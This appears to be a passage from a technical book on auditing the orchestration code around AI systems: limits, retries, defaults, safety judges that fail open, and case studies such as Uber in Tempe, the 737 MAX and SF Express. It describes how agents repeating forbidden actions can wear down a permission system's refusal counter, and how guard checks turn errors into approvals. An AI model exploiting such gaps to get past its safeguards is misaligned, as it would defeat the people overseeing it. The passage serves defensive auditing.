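These limits prevent an agent from running up a bill overnight, but they can also determine who gets help. Suppose a benefits office uses an agent to collect the documents for each application, with a limit of 100 steps. An applicant with one employer needs about 30 steps, and one who has had four jobs and moved twice needs 130. The agent finishes the first application but stops before finishing the second, so a limit meant to control costs results in worse service for people with complicated lives. A spending cap has the same effect. If the office raises either limit, it pays more for runs that would fail anyway.

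Joshi warns that on some code paths an agent can continue without advancing the step counter, so it never reaches its limit. His harness also stops waiting for an unresponsive provider after about ten minutes if a person is present, and after an hour or more if nobody is.

Claude Code goes back to asking the user after its permission system has refused a certain number of actions in a session. This helps if an automatic check is misfiring and blocking harmless work. But if an agent keeps trying forbidden actions, the user will eventually be asked to approve one, and may be tired and click "yes". Each background agent has its own count, so one agent's refusals do not affect another. With a limit of three, ten such agents could collect 20 refusals without any one reaching the limit.

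### Agents that keep searching

Step limits would matter less if agents stopped on their own when they were not making progress. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues tested seven agents in October 2026 to see whether they would. Each agent had eight actions to answer a question that needed facts from two documents. In some runs, the researchers made the search tool return unrelated paragraphs. They also asked, in a separate copy of the conversation, whether each result was useful, so that the question could not influence the agent.

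The agents whose judgments were recorded called the broken tool's results useless 97–100% of the time. Yet after five useless results in a row, five of the seven answered at most 7% of the questions. The others mostly searched until they ran out of actions. Claude Haiku 4.5 got five useless results in a row on 284 questions and answered one of them.

Zhang and colleagues then moved the decision into the harness. Once the agent had judged five results in a row useless, the harness allowed it only to answer. Across all conditions, including those in which the tool worked or recovered, Haiku's success rate rose from 50% to 60%, and four open models gained 3 to 7 percentage points. Putting the same rule in the prompt was much less effective. Some models followed it only partly, and others stopped early regardless of what they had found.

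Telling the agents how many actions they had was often just as good for accuracy, but they tended to answer only when they reached the limit. When the limit doubled from 8 to 16, the smaller models answered at the sixteenth action instead of the eighth and used about twice as many searches for no gain. With the five-strikes rule, the stopping point did not change.

Part of the benefit came from forcing an answer. A control rule that triggered as readily but at random moments did only 1 to 3 points worse than the real one. The number five also suits this test, in which a broken tool recovered after at most three failures or not at all. If a tool needs longer to recover, the rule can make the agent give up just before the results improve.

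The scoring also contains a value judgment. When the rule forced Haiku to answer those 284 questions, it got 114 right and 170 wrong. The test counted an unanswered question as wrong, so guessing could not lower the score. If wrong answers do harm, forcing an answer is worthwhile only if a wrong one does less than about two thirds as much harm as a right one does good. This may be true of trivia but probably not of drug doses, so for those the harness should let the agent stop and report that it found nothing.

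### Retrying an action that may already have happened

In the cases so far, a failed attempt changed nothing. Suppose instead that an agent sends a tenant's rent to the landlord and the bank's reply never arrives. The agent should send the payment again if it failed, but if it went through, a second attempt would pay the rent twice. A longer timeout reduces the uncertainty but doesn't remove it.

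Engineers can avoid much of this problem with an idempotency key, a label that the program attaches to a request. If the service receives a second request with the same key, it does not carry it out again. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) tests whether models use such keys correctly. Its four tasks come from software work, such as publishing a release or posting a comment. In each task, a call has timed out, and a lookup that may be out of date shows no result. The information available to the model is consistent with three situations, and the test replays the model's decision in all three. The table shows how many times the action happens.

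| Decision | The call failed | It is still running | It finished, but the lookup is out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry with the original key | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Retry with a different key or none | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Don't retry | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Without a key, someone has to choose between risking a duplicate and risking an omission. If the three situations were equally likely, retrying would be right only if an omission were more than twice as bad as a duplicate, by the same reasoning as for thresholds. A second meeting reminder is a small nuisance, so a program should usually resend it. A second rent payment could leave the tenant without money for food, but a missed one could lead to an eviction notice. A company can learn from its records how often timed-out calls went through, but it still has to decide which mistake is worse.

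With a valid key, the first row is safe in every situation, so the task tests whether the model detects this. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra chose that row in all 40 trials under every wording. GPT-5.6 Luna also chose it every time, except when the prompt mentioned a second key that offered no protection.

| Description of the second key | Luna retried safely | Luna retried with the wrong key | Luna left the task unresolved |
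|---|---|---|---|
| No second key | 40 of 40 | 0 | 0 |
| "Alternative key string" | 39 of 40 | 0 | 1 |
| "Unrelated key string (not a recommendation)" | 22 of 40 | 0 | 18 |
| "Candidate recovery key" | 10 of 40 | 11 | 19 |

Further phrasings gave a similar pattern. Luna retried safely in 27 of 120 trials when the prompt called the second key some kind of recovery key, and in 113 of 120 when it used a neutral description. Neither "alternative" nor "unrelated" produced any duplicates, so a test that counted only duplicates would have rated them equally good, although Luna left many more tasks unfinished with "unrelated".

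Listing "retry" first among the actions also made GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Terra retry less often, by 17 to 27 percentage points, in a separate test without keys. The instructions in that test were too vague to determine which choice was better, but few reviewers would suspect that the order of a list in the code could shift the balance between duplicates and omissions.

The main results come from four artificial tasks, with wordings that the researchers chose and one decision per trial. Longer tasks can be harder. In Limbo, another test that Liu and colleagues cite, agents could make up to 40 tool calls. When the original action went through late, GPT-5.6 Sol duplicated it 65% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 25%. But none of the 432 repeats that kept the original key produced a duplicate. This suggests that the orchestration code should choose the key, since it can create one per action and attach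 it to every retry. The code would then have to stop retrying before the key expires, which in RetryBench's scenario was after 24 hours.

### One second without braking: Uber in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB, the American agency that investigates transport accidents, found from the car's data that the sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing how it classified her.

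| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown, alternating | Standing still or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
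| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Whenever the label changed, the program stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. Herzberg was walking steadily across the road, but after each reset the software had no record of her movement and usually treated her as stationary. The earlier positions were hers, and the software needed them to detect that she was crossing. A reset can make sense if a new label means that the system has confused two objects, because the old positions would then belong to something else.

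The software recognized an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, and a second rule then delayed its response. Uber had programmed the car to suppress braking for one second in an emergency while the software checked the hazard and looked for another path, or until the driver took over. The company worried that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. That danger is real, because a car that stops suddenly can be hit from behind. The delay protected people in and around the car from false alarms, but it put anyone who was actually in front of the car at greater risk.

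When the second ended, the car was still heading for Herzberg. Uber had also limited how hard the car could brake by itself, and it could no longer avoid her within those limits. The software was not designed to brake as hard as it could just to reduce the severity of a crash, so it sounded an alert and began slowing the car gradually 0.2 seconds before the impact. The car hit her at 39 mph.

Removing the one-second delay alone might have changed little, because the limit on braking would still have applied. Volvo, which built the car, simulated its own emergency braking system, which Uber's setup switched off in self-driving mode. Volvo's system would have started to brake 1.4 seconds before the impact, only 0.2 seconds earlier than Uber's software recognized the emergency. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 simulated versions of her walk and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.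 The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but it suggests that even after recognizing the emergency so late, Uber's car could have saved her by braking hard at once.

Testing each component separately could easily have missed this problem. The system reported no sensor failures on the trip, and investigators found no relevant mechanical defect. A test of the classifier would have found some wrong labels, but every classifier produces those. The path predictor could have done well on objects with stable labels, and a test of the delay would have confirmed that it lasted one second. The danger arose because unstable labels erased the object's history, which made the prediction too late to leave time for the delay.

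The delay also relied on the operator, but the car did not alert her when the delay began. She was looking down for most of the last six seconds, and her phone was streaming a television show. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and criticized Uber for poor oversight and for cutting operators per car from two to one.

After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes and to brake even when braking can only make a crash less severe. Uber told investigators that the revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact (Fortune, 2019). Because Uber changed many things at once, this figure doesn't show how much any one rule mattered.

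### A limit that reset: the Boeing 737 MAX

Lion Air 610 crashed on October 29, 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines 302 crashed on March 10, 2019, killing 157. Both planes were Boeing 737 MAX airliners, and on both flights a function called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high. MCAS had no AI model, but like orchestration code, it turned a reading into an action.

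MCAS was meant to make the MAX handle like earlier 737s when the nose really was too high. The plane had two sensors for this angle, one on each side, but MCAS used only one at a time. The FAA (2022), the American aviation regulator, lists this as a safety issue in its review of the plane, along with "MCAS Reset Generates Repetitive MCAS Commands".

Each MCAS activation could move the tail surface only a limited distance, and pilots could interrupt it with a switch on the control wheel. But MCAS reset when they released the switch, and if the sensor still showed too high an angle five seconds later, it pushed the nose down again. The limit applied to each activation, not to the total, like a retry limit that resets every round. If the pilots undid four fifths of each push, five pushes would leave the plane with as much nose-down trim as one full push left uncorrected.

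The reset was sensible because the nose can rise too high more than once in a flight, and a function that worked only once would not respond the second time. Each new activation would have responded to a real problem if the sensor had been working, but with a broken sensor, MCAS treated the pilots' correction as the start of a new event. MCAS activated four times on the Ethiopian flight, according to SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*, and the crew eventually could not overcome it.

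Boeing's safety assessment rated an unwanted MCAS activation as "Major", well below catastrophic, and assumed that pilots would react within three seconds. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* reports that Indonesian investigators concluded that the assumptions about pilots, "coupled with the repetitive MCAS activations", turned out to be wrong. Boeing had not examined repeated activations caused by an error. A moderate rating may well be right for a single activation that a pilot quickly corrects, but it doesn't apply to one that keeps recurring.

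Boeing's simulator tests also left out the sensor fault that would set off MCAS. NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* explains that they reproduced only the resulting movement of the tail. In a real plane, the faulty sensor also triggers a shaking control column and warnings about speed and altitude. The pilots in the simulator had one problem to solve, while the crews of the two flights had several at once and little time to work out that the problems shared a cause.

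The reset was only part of what went wrong. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the official Indonesian report on the Lion Air crash, lists nine contributing factors, including a badly calibrated replacement sensor, missing maintenance records and the crew's difficulty managing the emergency.

Boeing's revision changed both rules. Air101 (2019) reported that the FAA's deputy administrator told Congress MCAS would compare the two sensors and stay off if they differed by 5.5 degrees or more, and that it could activate only once unless the problem had been "completely resolved". When the sensors disagree, there is no way to tell from them alone which one is wrong, so the plane now flies without MCAS. Pilots may notice slightly different handling in a rare situation, but a single bad reading can no longer make MCAS push the nose down.

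## Defaults and error handling

On the revised 737 MAX, MCAS stays off when the two sensors disagree. Engineers call this a default, a rule for what a system does when a component fails or no other rule applies. A default that lets a case through fails open, and one that blocks it fails closed.

Security engineers usually recommend failing closed. MITRE's *OWASP Top Ten 2025 Category A10:2025*, an entry in a public catalog of software weaknesses, lists "Not Failing Securely ('Failing Open')". *Countermind* (2025), a proposed security architecture for language models, blocks requests if one of its components breaks. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026) describes the same principle at the Large Hadron Collider, where a fail-safe system withdraws permission to operate once it can no longer guarantee protection.

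Halting a collider mostly delays research, but a mobile network that shut down whenever its AI controller failed would cut off calls to the ambulance service. *Agentic AI-RAN* (2026) therefore proposes a different default for such networks: if the language model times out, the network keeps following the last plan it validated and logs the timeout for its operators. Neither failing open nor failing closed is neutral, because the first exposes people to whatever the check was meant to stop and the second burdens everyone who needed the system to work.

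### A missing score in the screening service

The screening service fails open, because line C enters a 0 when a judge gives no readable reply. If one judge is unavailable for six hours and messages arrive evenly through the day, the average for 2,500 messages cannot exceed 0.67. The program therefore delivers all of them, and the day's flags fall from 400 to 300. Reviewers can handle only 200 messages, so their queue stays full and they have no reason to suspect anything. A manager who saw the flag rate drop from 4% to 3% might conclude that fraud was declining.

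The company could choose another default for a missing score.

| Default | Other two judges give 0.9 and 0.8 | Other two judges give 0.6 and 0.6 | All three judges are unavailable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as 0 | 0.57, deliver | 0.40, deliver | Deliver everything |
| Average the remaining scores | 0.85, hold | 0.60, deliver | Nothing to average |
| Count it as 1 | 0.90, hold | 0.73, hold | Hold everything |

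When one of the three judges fails, averaging the remaining scores is probably the best choice. When all three fail, there are no scores to average and the program may crash, so someone still has to decide whether to deliver everything or hold everything.

If 300 of the day's 10,000 messages are harmful, failing open during a day-long outage delivers those 300, while failing closed holds up the 9,700 harmless ones. Failing closed is worthwhile only if a miss is more than 32 times as bad as a false alarm. If a quarter of the messages scoring 0.70 are harmful, the service's threshold implies that a miss is only about three times as bad as a false alarm, so by the company's own priorities the service should fail open in a total outage.

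That conclusion can reverse if the outage is short or if failures depend on what the messages say. A short hold does less harm than a long one, so if the judges come back after ten minutes, the program could hold messages until then and score them late. The calculation also assumes that failures are unrelated to content. A scammer who learns to write messages that produce unreadable replies can exploit a default that fails open, and harmful messages will then be much more common among the failures than among messages in general. This is the main reason security engineers distrust failing open.

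#### How often judges fail

A default matters little if the program almost never uses it, and published failure rates vary widely. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) reports that fewer than 0.01% of a judge's replies on open-ended questions had to be read by a backup method. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) gives only an upper limit of 3% for each of seven judges. If retries never helped, a failure rate of 0.01% per judge would guarantee delivery of about 3 of the service's 10,000 daily messages, and a rate of 3% would guarantee delivery of about 870.

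The failures may also be concentrated in one group. *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (2026) found that the share of unreadable judge replies depended strongly on the language and the prompt. Suppose each judge fails on 0.1% of the 9,000 messages in the majority language and on 5% of the 1,000 in the minority language. The 0 in line C then guarantees delivery for about 27 majority-language messages and 143 minority-language messages.

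The same default of 0 can be strict in another program. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026), an unreadable judge reply gives the tested model a score of 0.0, which counts as a safety failure. The paper reports that this never happened in 72,620 judgments, so the default had no effect on its results. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) sends an unreadable multiple-choice answer to a backup judge and, if that fails, leaves it out of the accuracy figure rather than counting it as wrong. Its records show which method produced each verdict, so a reader can separate the answers the backup judge interpreted from the others.

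### Errors recorded as approvals

An outage is hard to notice if the program records it as an ordinary result. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 496 places where 40 open-source agent systems call a model. AI agents worked out which checks each place needed and compared them with the checks in the code, and people reviewed the results. The study found code that failed open in 30 of the 40 systems, for example by replacing an invalid reply with a default or passing a failure on as a normal result.

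An optional safety check in Gemini CLI asks a model whether a proposed action complies with a security policy. If the reply is empty or unreadable, or if the request fails, the check returns "ALLOW". Two later safeguards would block the action if they received an error, but the check has already turned the error into an approval. A reviewer who looked only at those two safeguards would wrongly conclude that the system fails closed.

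STORM, a system that researches and writes articles, checks whether a topic is appropriate, but its default depends on how the check fails. It asks a model to reply "Yes." or "No." The code rejects the topic only if the reply begins with "No", so it approves the topic if the model replies with a lowercase "no" or declines to answer. If the code raises an error, the program rejects the topic.

Weng and colleagues found 146 cases of failing open, but only 23 affected an output that an attacker could exploit. Correcting the default would have limited only one of those attacks and fully stopped none. However, their security test excluded flaws that only lower quality or need an unusual configuration, so it doesn't measure harm from ordinary outages.

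Some companies document that their systems fail open. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* explains that if the content filter in Azure OpenAI is down or too slow, the request "still completes without content filtering". The response carries status code 200, which normally means success, but includes an error message showing that the filter did not run. Microsoft advises developers to check for this message, which lets them fail closed if they want to. A developer who overlooks the advice will fail open without having decided to.

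A check can also run correctly and have no effect. In NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit for adding safety checks to AI applications, a detector reported a match for forbidden text, but the program allowed the text because no code connected the match to the decision to block. *Monitor-Validity Failures* (Liao, 2026) reports 18 confirmed failures of this general kind in 11 projects. For each, Liao sent a harmless marker through the old and repaired versions and recorded whether it reached the monitor and whether the right action followed. Liao chose cases that were practical to reproduce, so the count can't be used to estimate how common such failures are.

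Strange totals can expose a silent failure. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) describes an experiment in which a judge's verdicts on a small model's trivia answers came out as 190 correct, 10 retracted and none incorrect. The researchers had already read some wrong answers, so they knew this was impossible. Their code searched each verdict for the word "CORRECT", which also appears inside "INCORRECT", so it counted wrong answers as correct. The screening service could similarly raise an alarm when, for example, one judge gives hundreds of messages in a row a score of exactly 0.

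### Backup models

A program can also send a failed request to another model instead of entering a default value. Joshi describes two policies for agent harnesses. One switches models only when the chosen model is overloaded or unavailable. The other also switches after server errors and usage limits, through a chain of up to about three models. The second policy keeps work going more often, but a user who picked a company for its privacy terms may get a reply from another company. Joshi says the harness must label every reply from a model the user did not choose. It should return to the chosen model only once that model's account is available again.

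A backup model can also shift the real threshold, just as a new version of a judge model can. If a backup judge in the screening service scores messages 0.3 lower than the judge it replaces, the program holds only messages that would normally average 0.80 or more.

A poor backup may be worse than none. *KinyaMed* (2026) describes a medical triage tool for Kinyarwanda, the main language of Rwanda. When no model was available, an early version matched keywords instead. It caught only a small minority of critical cases and sent most of the others to the routine queue with a confident message. The exact rates are lost because nobody saved the script that measured them. The developers removed the backup because "nobody triages a patient the system has already triaged", and the tool now returns an error that tells staff to triage the patient themselves. This default depends on staff being free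 to do so, which matters more because none of the models tested so far has met the developers' standard.

### Approval by default at SF Express

At the Chinese carrier SF Express, a default kept an AI model from receiving any of the cases it was meant to handle. *Trace2Policy* (Zha, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that audits disputes over liability for damaged parcels. It recommends approving or rejecting each claim, and a human auditor then decides. The company used it for 22 days on 3,349 cases.

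The program has 1,193 lines of Python. It checks each case against about nine layers of rules in a fixed order and skips the remaining rules once one produces a decision. The code that calls the AI model for unresolved cases begins at line 857. But a branch at lines 843 to 855 approves every case that is still undecided, so the program never calls the model.

The documentation stated that "<1%" of cases reached the model. Zha and colleagues compared the recorded reason for each decision in three datasets with the fixed texts that the rules produce. They found no reason written by the model, so the true figure was 0%. The documentation described an earlier version, in which the model came before the default approval. The difference is tiny, but anyone who relied on the old figure would have believed that the model reviewed the hardest cases.

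To find out whether the model would have helped, Zha and colleagues removed the default approval and let undecided cases go to Claude Opus 4.6. In the initial test on the first dataset, a network setting made every call fail, and the program turned each failure into an approval. The results barely changed because the test was comparing the default with itself. The sign of this error was that the program had sent 13.5% of cases to the model and received no answers.

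With the network setting fixed, accuracy fell on all three datasets.

| | Cases used to develop the rules | Cases held back for testing | Cases from a recent week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 993 | 1,462 | 894 |
| Cases sent to the model | 13.3% | 15.6% | 19.7% |
| Accuracy without the model | 79.6% | 77.3% | 76.8% |
| Accuracy with the model | 78.6% | 74.4% | 72.5% |
| Change in percentage points | −1.0 | −2.9 | −4.3 |
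| False rejections, without → with the model | 44 → 59 | 59 → 140 | 86 → 96 |

Zha and colleagues attribute the losses entirely to false rejections, but the last column does not fit this explanation. A drop of 4.3 points means about 38 more errors, but only 10 of them are false rejections. The starting figures of 59 and 86 are probably swapped, because other results in the paper imply nearly 90 false rejections on the held-back cases and about 55 on the recent ones.

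#### What accuracy leaves out

Auditors approve about three quarters of all claims, so a program can score well without examining anything.

| | Development cases | Held-back cases | Recent cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of approving everything | 74.6% | 76.6% | 74.6% |
| Accuracy of the pipeline | 79.6% | 77.3% | 76.8% |
| Share of the pipeline's rejections that were right (precision) | 69% | 53% | 59% |
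| Share of claims deserving rejection that it rejected (recall) | 39% | 29% | 34% |
| F1 score for rejections | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.43 |

On the held-back cases, the whole pipeline beats a single line of code that approves every claim. The margin is 0.7 points, or about 10 cases. The F1 score combines precision and recall, and a perfect program would score 1. The pipeline has low F1 scores mainly because its recall is poor, since it approves 61–71% of the claims that auditors reject. On the development cases, it makes about 155 wrong approvals and 44 wrong rejections.

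Accuracy counts wrongful approvals and wrongful rejections equally. But someone who worked on the rules left a comment in the code recommending erring toward rejection, because staff can reconsider a rejected claim, whereas "approval is irreversible". The default instead approves any claim the rules leave undecided.

The model that lowered accuracy may still have improved the decisions if wrong approvals are sufficiently worse than wrong rejections. On the development cases, it added 15 wrong rejections but only about 10 errors overall, so it prevented about five wrong approvals. Turning it on is worthwhile if a wrong approval is more than three times as bad as a wrong rejection. On the held-back cases, a wrong approval would have to be more than about 4.5 times as bad, assuming the two starting figures are swapped. On the recent cases, the model prevented almost no wrong approvals, so no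 ratio would justify using it.

#### The default as a calibrated prior

Zha and colleagues defend the default as a "calibrated prior". When the evidence is inconclusive, the program approves the claim because most claims deserve approval, and the team had tuned the rules for 22 days with this in mind. The model, by contrast, rejected far too often. This is a good argument if the aim is accuracy. If three quarters of the undecided claims deserve approval, approving them all also does less harm than rejecting them all, as long as a wrong approval is less than three times as bad as a wrong rejection. But three quarters is the share among all claims, and the share among undecided claims may differ.

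Zha and colleagues acknowledge that the prior also works only for the kind of cases that shaped it. On a separate set of 139 cases, the pipeline scored 74.1%. Approving everything would have scored 77.0%, and Opus 4.6 without any rules scored 82.7%.

Another caveat is that the auditors whose decisions serve as the correct answers see the program's recommendation first and may follow it. Suppose the program approves 100 undecided claims, 30 of them deserve rejection, and the auditors accept 10 of those mistakes. The measured error rate is then 20% instead of 30%, and the default looks better calibrated than it is. Zha and colleagues say that this could inflate their accuracy figures by an unknown amount, and they propose a study in which auditors decide without seeing the recommendation.

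For now, an auditor can overrule the default. Zha and colleagues suggest that high-confidence cases could gradually skip human review, but the program's confidence would be a poor way to choose them. On the 139 cases, its confidence was high for 70% of its correct decisions and 64% of its wrong ones.

### What to record about each default

An auditor should record five facts about each default, as in these two examples.

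| | Screening service | SF Express |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A judge gives no readable reply in four attempts | The evidence is inconclusive and no earlier rule has decided |
| Frequency | Unknown until someone counts the failures | At least 13–20% of cases in the three datasets |
| Outcome | The judge's score becomes 0, and the program delivers the message | The program recommends approval |
| Log entry | None | A fixed reason text |
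| Owner | Nobody | A curator wrote the rules |

The trigger should cover every kind of failure, because a program may treat a timeout differently from a garbled reply, as STORM does. An auditor can cause each failure on purpose and trace its effect through to the program's final action.

The auditor has to get the frequency from logs and should break it down by language or other relevant groups. This is possible only if the log distinguishes a missing answer from a real one. The screening service should record "no score" and the reason, even if it then uses a 0 in the calculation. The auditor can then replay past cases to see how many outcomes a different default would change.

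The owner should be someone who can decide how much harm from the default is acceptable, which may not be the programmer who wrote the line. At SF Express, the owner could be the manager responsible for wrongly approved claims. The owner should also set a limit on the default's use. The screening company might accept ten minutes of unscreened messages but want an engineer woken after that. Someone has to choose that limit before the judges fail.

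## How to audit these choices: methods from software assurance

An auditor has to find a default before asking what triggers it, how often it is used and who owns it. Thresholds, weights and retry rules also have to be found before they can be examined. Engineers in aviation and other industries where software can kill people have methods for finding such choices, tracing them to a reason and testing them. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) adapts several of these methods to AI and sets out an internal audit in five stages: scoping, mapping, collecting documents, testing and reflection. For the screening service, this kind of audit begins with a list of settings and ends with a written argument that someone in authority has to accept or reject.

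### Listing the settings

The quickest way to start is static analysis, in which a program searches source code without running it. A search for numbers in the screening service finds five of its 13 settings: the 0 for a missing score, the four attempts, the 30-second timeout, the threshold and the review limit. It misses the averaging in line H and the rule in line M that keeps unreviewed messages on hold. A script that also lists every branch and loop exit finds more, but someone still has to read the program. Joshi counted 62 exits in the function that runs one turn of his agent harness. His full set of tests reached all of them, but one group of tests alone reached only 16.

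Other settings are stored outside the source code. The judges' prompts define what a scam is. The company's account with each model provider determines which version of a judge replies. A feature flag, a switch that operators can flip without releasing new code, might turn off the third judge for some users. An auditor should therefore copy the running service's configuration as well as read the code.

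This matters more as developers move rules out of prompts, a trend that Barbaste and colleagues observed over three months. The prompts for Codex's newest models no longer included instructions not to commit changes (save them to the project's history) or add unrequested extras, and feature flags controlled this behavior instead. Mistral had dropped the "Never Commit" rule from its harness, Mistral Vibe, and was testing a new prompt sent from its servers, so two users could get different rules on the same day. Codex's code also nearly doubled in size over those three months, and a list of its settings from April would have been badly out of date by July.

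Moving a rule into configuration usually makes it easier to find and enforce, but many rules that users write are never moved there. Claude Code reads a file called CLAUDE.md, in which users give it instructions in plain language. *When "Do Not" Is Not deny* (Yan, 2026) compared the security rules in 481 of these files, collected in August 2026, with the controls built into Claude Code. Only about 4–16% of the rules had a matching control, and the figure was 4.4% on the strictest standard. A user can enforce "never run npm publish" by blocking that command, but no built-in control can enforce "never put customer secrets in logs", because the model has to judge what counts as a secret. Nothing in the file shows which of these rules has a matching control.

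A team can add its own scripts to enforce a rule that has no built-in control, and Yan did not test how well models obey the written rules. Still, the lack of built-in controls is a good reason to record, for each setting, whether code enforces it or a prompt only requests it. For example, the screening program would not check whether the judges followed a prompt instruction to "give any threat against a child at least 0.9".

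In Yan's work, a search for words such as "must" and "never" found only 63 of the 95 security rules that a person found by reading 50 files in full. An AI classifier then overestimated how many rules had a control, and people rejected about two thirds of the matches it proposed. An auditor can use such tools for a first list but should check a sample of files by hand.

### Linking each setting to a reason and an owner

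Aviation has a strict version of the next step, traceability. Under DO-178C, the standard that the FAA accepts for airliner software, developers must be able to trace each requirement to its code and tests, and trace the code back to its requirement. The more dangerous a failure would be, the more evidence they need.

Requirements never settle every detail, so developers have to add some of their own. Engineers call these additions derived requirements. Under DO-178C, developers have to explain why each one exists and pass it to the people who assess the safety of the whole aircraft. Most settings in orchestration code are derived requirements in this sense, although few companies treat them that way. The screening company's policy might be to stop threats and scams without unreasonable delay, which doesn't tell a programmer whether to type 0.60 or 0.70. A trace record for line I could look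 like this:

```
setting       I: threshold = 0.70
requirement   "Stop threats and scams without unreasonable delay"
derived       yes, the policy gives no number
reason        none found; same value as in a vendor's example code
set by        a programmer who has since left
owner         nobody; proposed: head of user safety
```

"None found" is a useful entry. If the auditor or the new owner made up a plausible reason afterwards, the record would suggest that someone had weighed delays against scams.

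Tracing every constant in a harness the size of Codex would take years. Under the working test, an auditor needs a full record only for settings that shift burdens between people.

#### Colorado's benefits system

Colorado shows what can happen without such records. In September 2004 the state launched a computer system to decide who qualified for Medicaid, food stamps and other benefits. State programmers translated the law into tables of rules, and a contractor built the software that applied them. *Technological Due Process* (Citron, 2008) reports that by April 2007 more than 900 incorrect rules had gone into the system.

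One rule denied Medicaid to patients with breast or cervical cancer based on income and asset limits found in neither federal nor state law. Other rules wrongly denied Medicaid to pregnant women and stopped food stamps for people with past drug problems. Some errors favored applicants, such as a rule that gave food stamps to students who worked fewer hours than federal law required. The system made hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions. The error rate for food stamps rose from about 2.9% before the launch to 7.4% in 2005, and the federal government demanded more than $10 million back from the state.

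Most of these rules were not value judgments under the working test, because the law left no room for judgment. *The Automated Administrative State* (2020) likewise attributes the wrong rules in benefits systems more often to "mistake or inattention" than to intent. But the same record would have helped with both mistakes and value judgments. If every row in Colorado's tables had required a legal citation, whoever entered the asset limit for cancer patients would have had no law to cite.

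A harder case was a question that asked applicants for food stamps whether they were beggars. A programmer may have invented it while interpreting the rules, or a policy official may have asked for it. Citron filed a public records request for the rule tables and the programmers' notes but received only lists of corrections, so she could not find out which. The system kept no trail of the facts and rules behind each decision, so someone who lost benefits could not easily tell whether the state had applied the wrong rule or used the wrong facts. Caseworkers made the records even less reliable by entering fictitious data to get around the errors.

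The bad rule also stayed in use for 22 months after a newspaper reported the problem with cancer patients in May 2005. Programmers corrected it in March 2007. An owner with the authority to order a correction might have had it fixed sooner.

Colorado still uses the system. The Colorado Center on Law and Policy's *Reform the Colorado Benefits Management System* (2025) puts the state's spending on its current contractor, Deloitte, at no less than $315 million since 2018. According to the Georgetown Center on Poverty and Inequality's *Colorado Seizes the Moment to Rebuild a People-Centered Benefits System* (2026), a caseworker could have to go through 80 screens to process a moderately complex application.

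Newer systems could be even harder to trace. *Evaluation as Due Process*, by Ho, Martin and colleagues, mentions a state agency that claimed its AI system "taught itself" all of the state's eligibility rules. If that is true, an auditor may not have a table of rules to compare with the law.

### Asking who is harmed in each direction

Once the settings have owners, the auditor asks what happens if each one is wrong, in both directions. Safety engineers call this hazard analysis.

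| Setting | If it is too low or too short | If it is too high or too long |
|---|---|---|
| I, threshold | Honest senders wait | Recipients get more threats and scams |
| C, value for a missing score | Recipients lose protection when a judge fails | Senders wait when a judge fails |
| E, timeout | Slow judges count as 0, so recipients of long messages lose protection | Senders of long messages wait |
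| L, review limit | Harmless messages stay on hold | The company pays more, and staff read more private messages |

If both columns list people, someone has to choose between the two groups. If only one does, the setting may not involve a tradeoff, and the company can move it in the harmless direction.

Engineers use several methods to fill in such tables. In failure mode and effects analysis, they list the ways each component can fail and the effects of each failure. They often rate each failure's severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 and multiply the three ratings. The result can rank a frequent nuisance above a rare disaster, as can any score with badly chosen weights.

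Orchestration code can do harm even when every component works as designed, as Uber's did in Tempe. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), developed by Nancy Leveson and colleagues at MIT, suits such cases better because it starts from a system's actions. For each action, analysts ask whether harm could result from taking it, not taking it, taking it too early or too late, or stopping it too soon or continuing it too long.

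In the screening service, the action to examine is holding a message. The familiar errors are failing to hold a scam and holding a landlord's reply. An auditor who also asks whether messages can be held too long will find a new error, because line M has no time limit. Unreviewed messages accumulate, reaching 6,000 after a month of ordinary days. The programmer may have meant "keep the others on hold" to last only until the next morning.

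### Boundary tests and deliberate changes

A boundary test checks a program's behavior at the point where it should change. In the screening service that point is 0.70, and tests at 0.68 and 0.72 miss it. If all three judges give exactly 0.70, the average is 0.70 and the program should hold the message. But computers store most decimal fractions only approximately. In standard floating-point arithmetic, the three scores add up to 2.0999999999999996 and the average comes out as 0.6999999999999998. Unless the program rounds the result, it delivers the message.

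This error affects few people, but the same approach works at the other boundaries. The auditor can test how the code handles 201 flagged messages in one day, a readable reply that arrives just after 30 seconds, and a genuine score of 0 from a judge.

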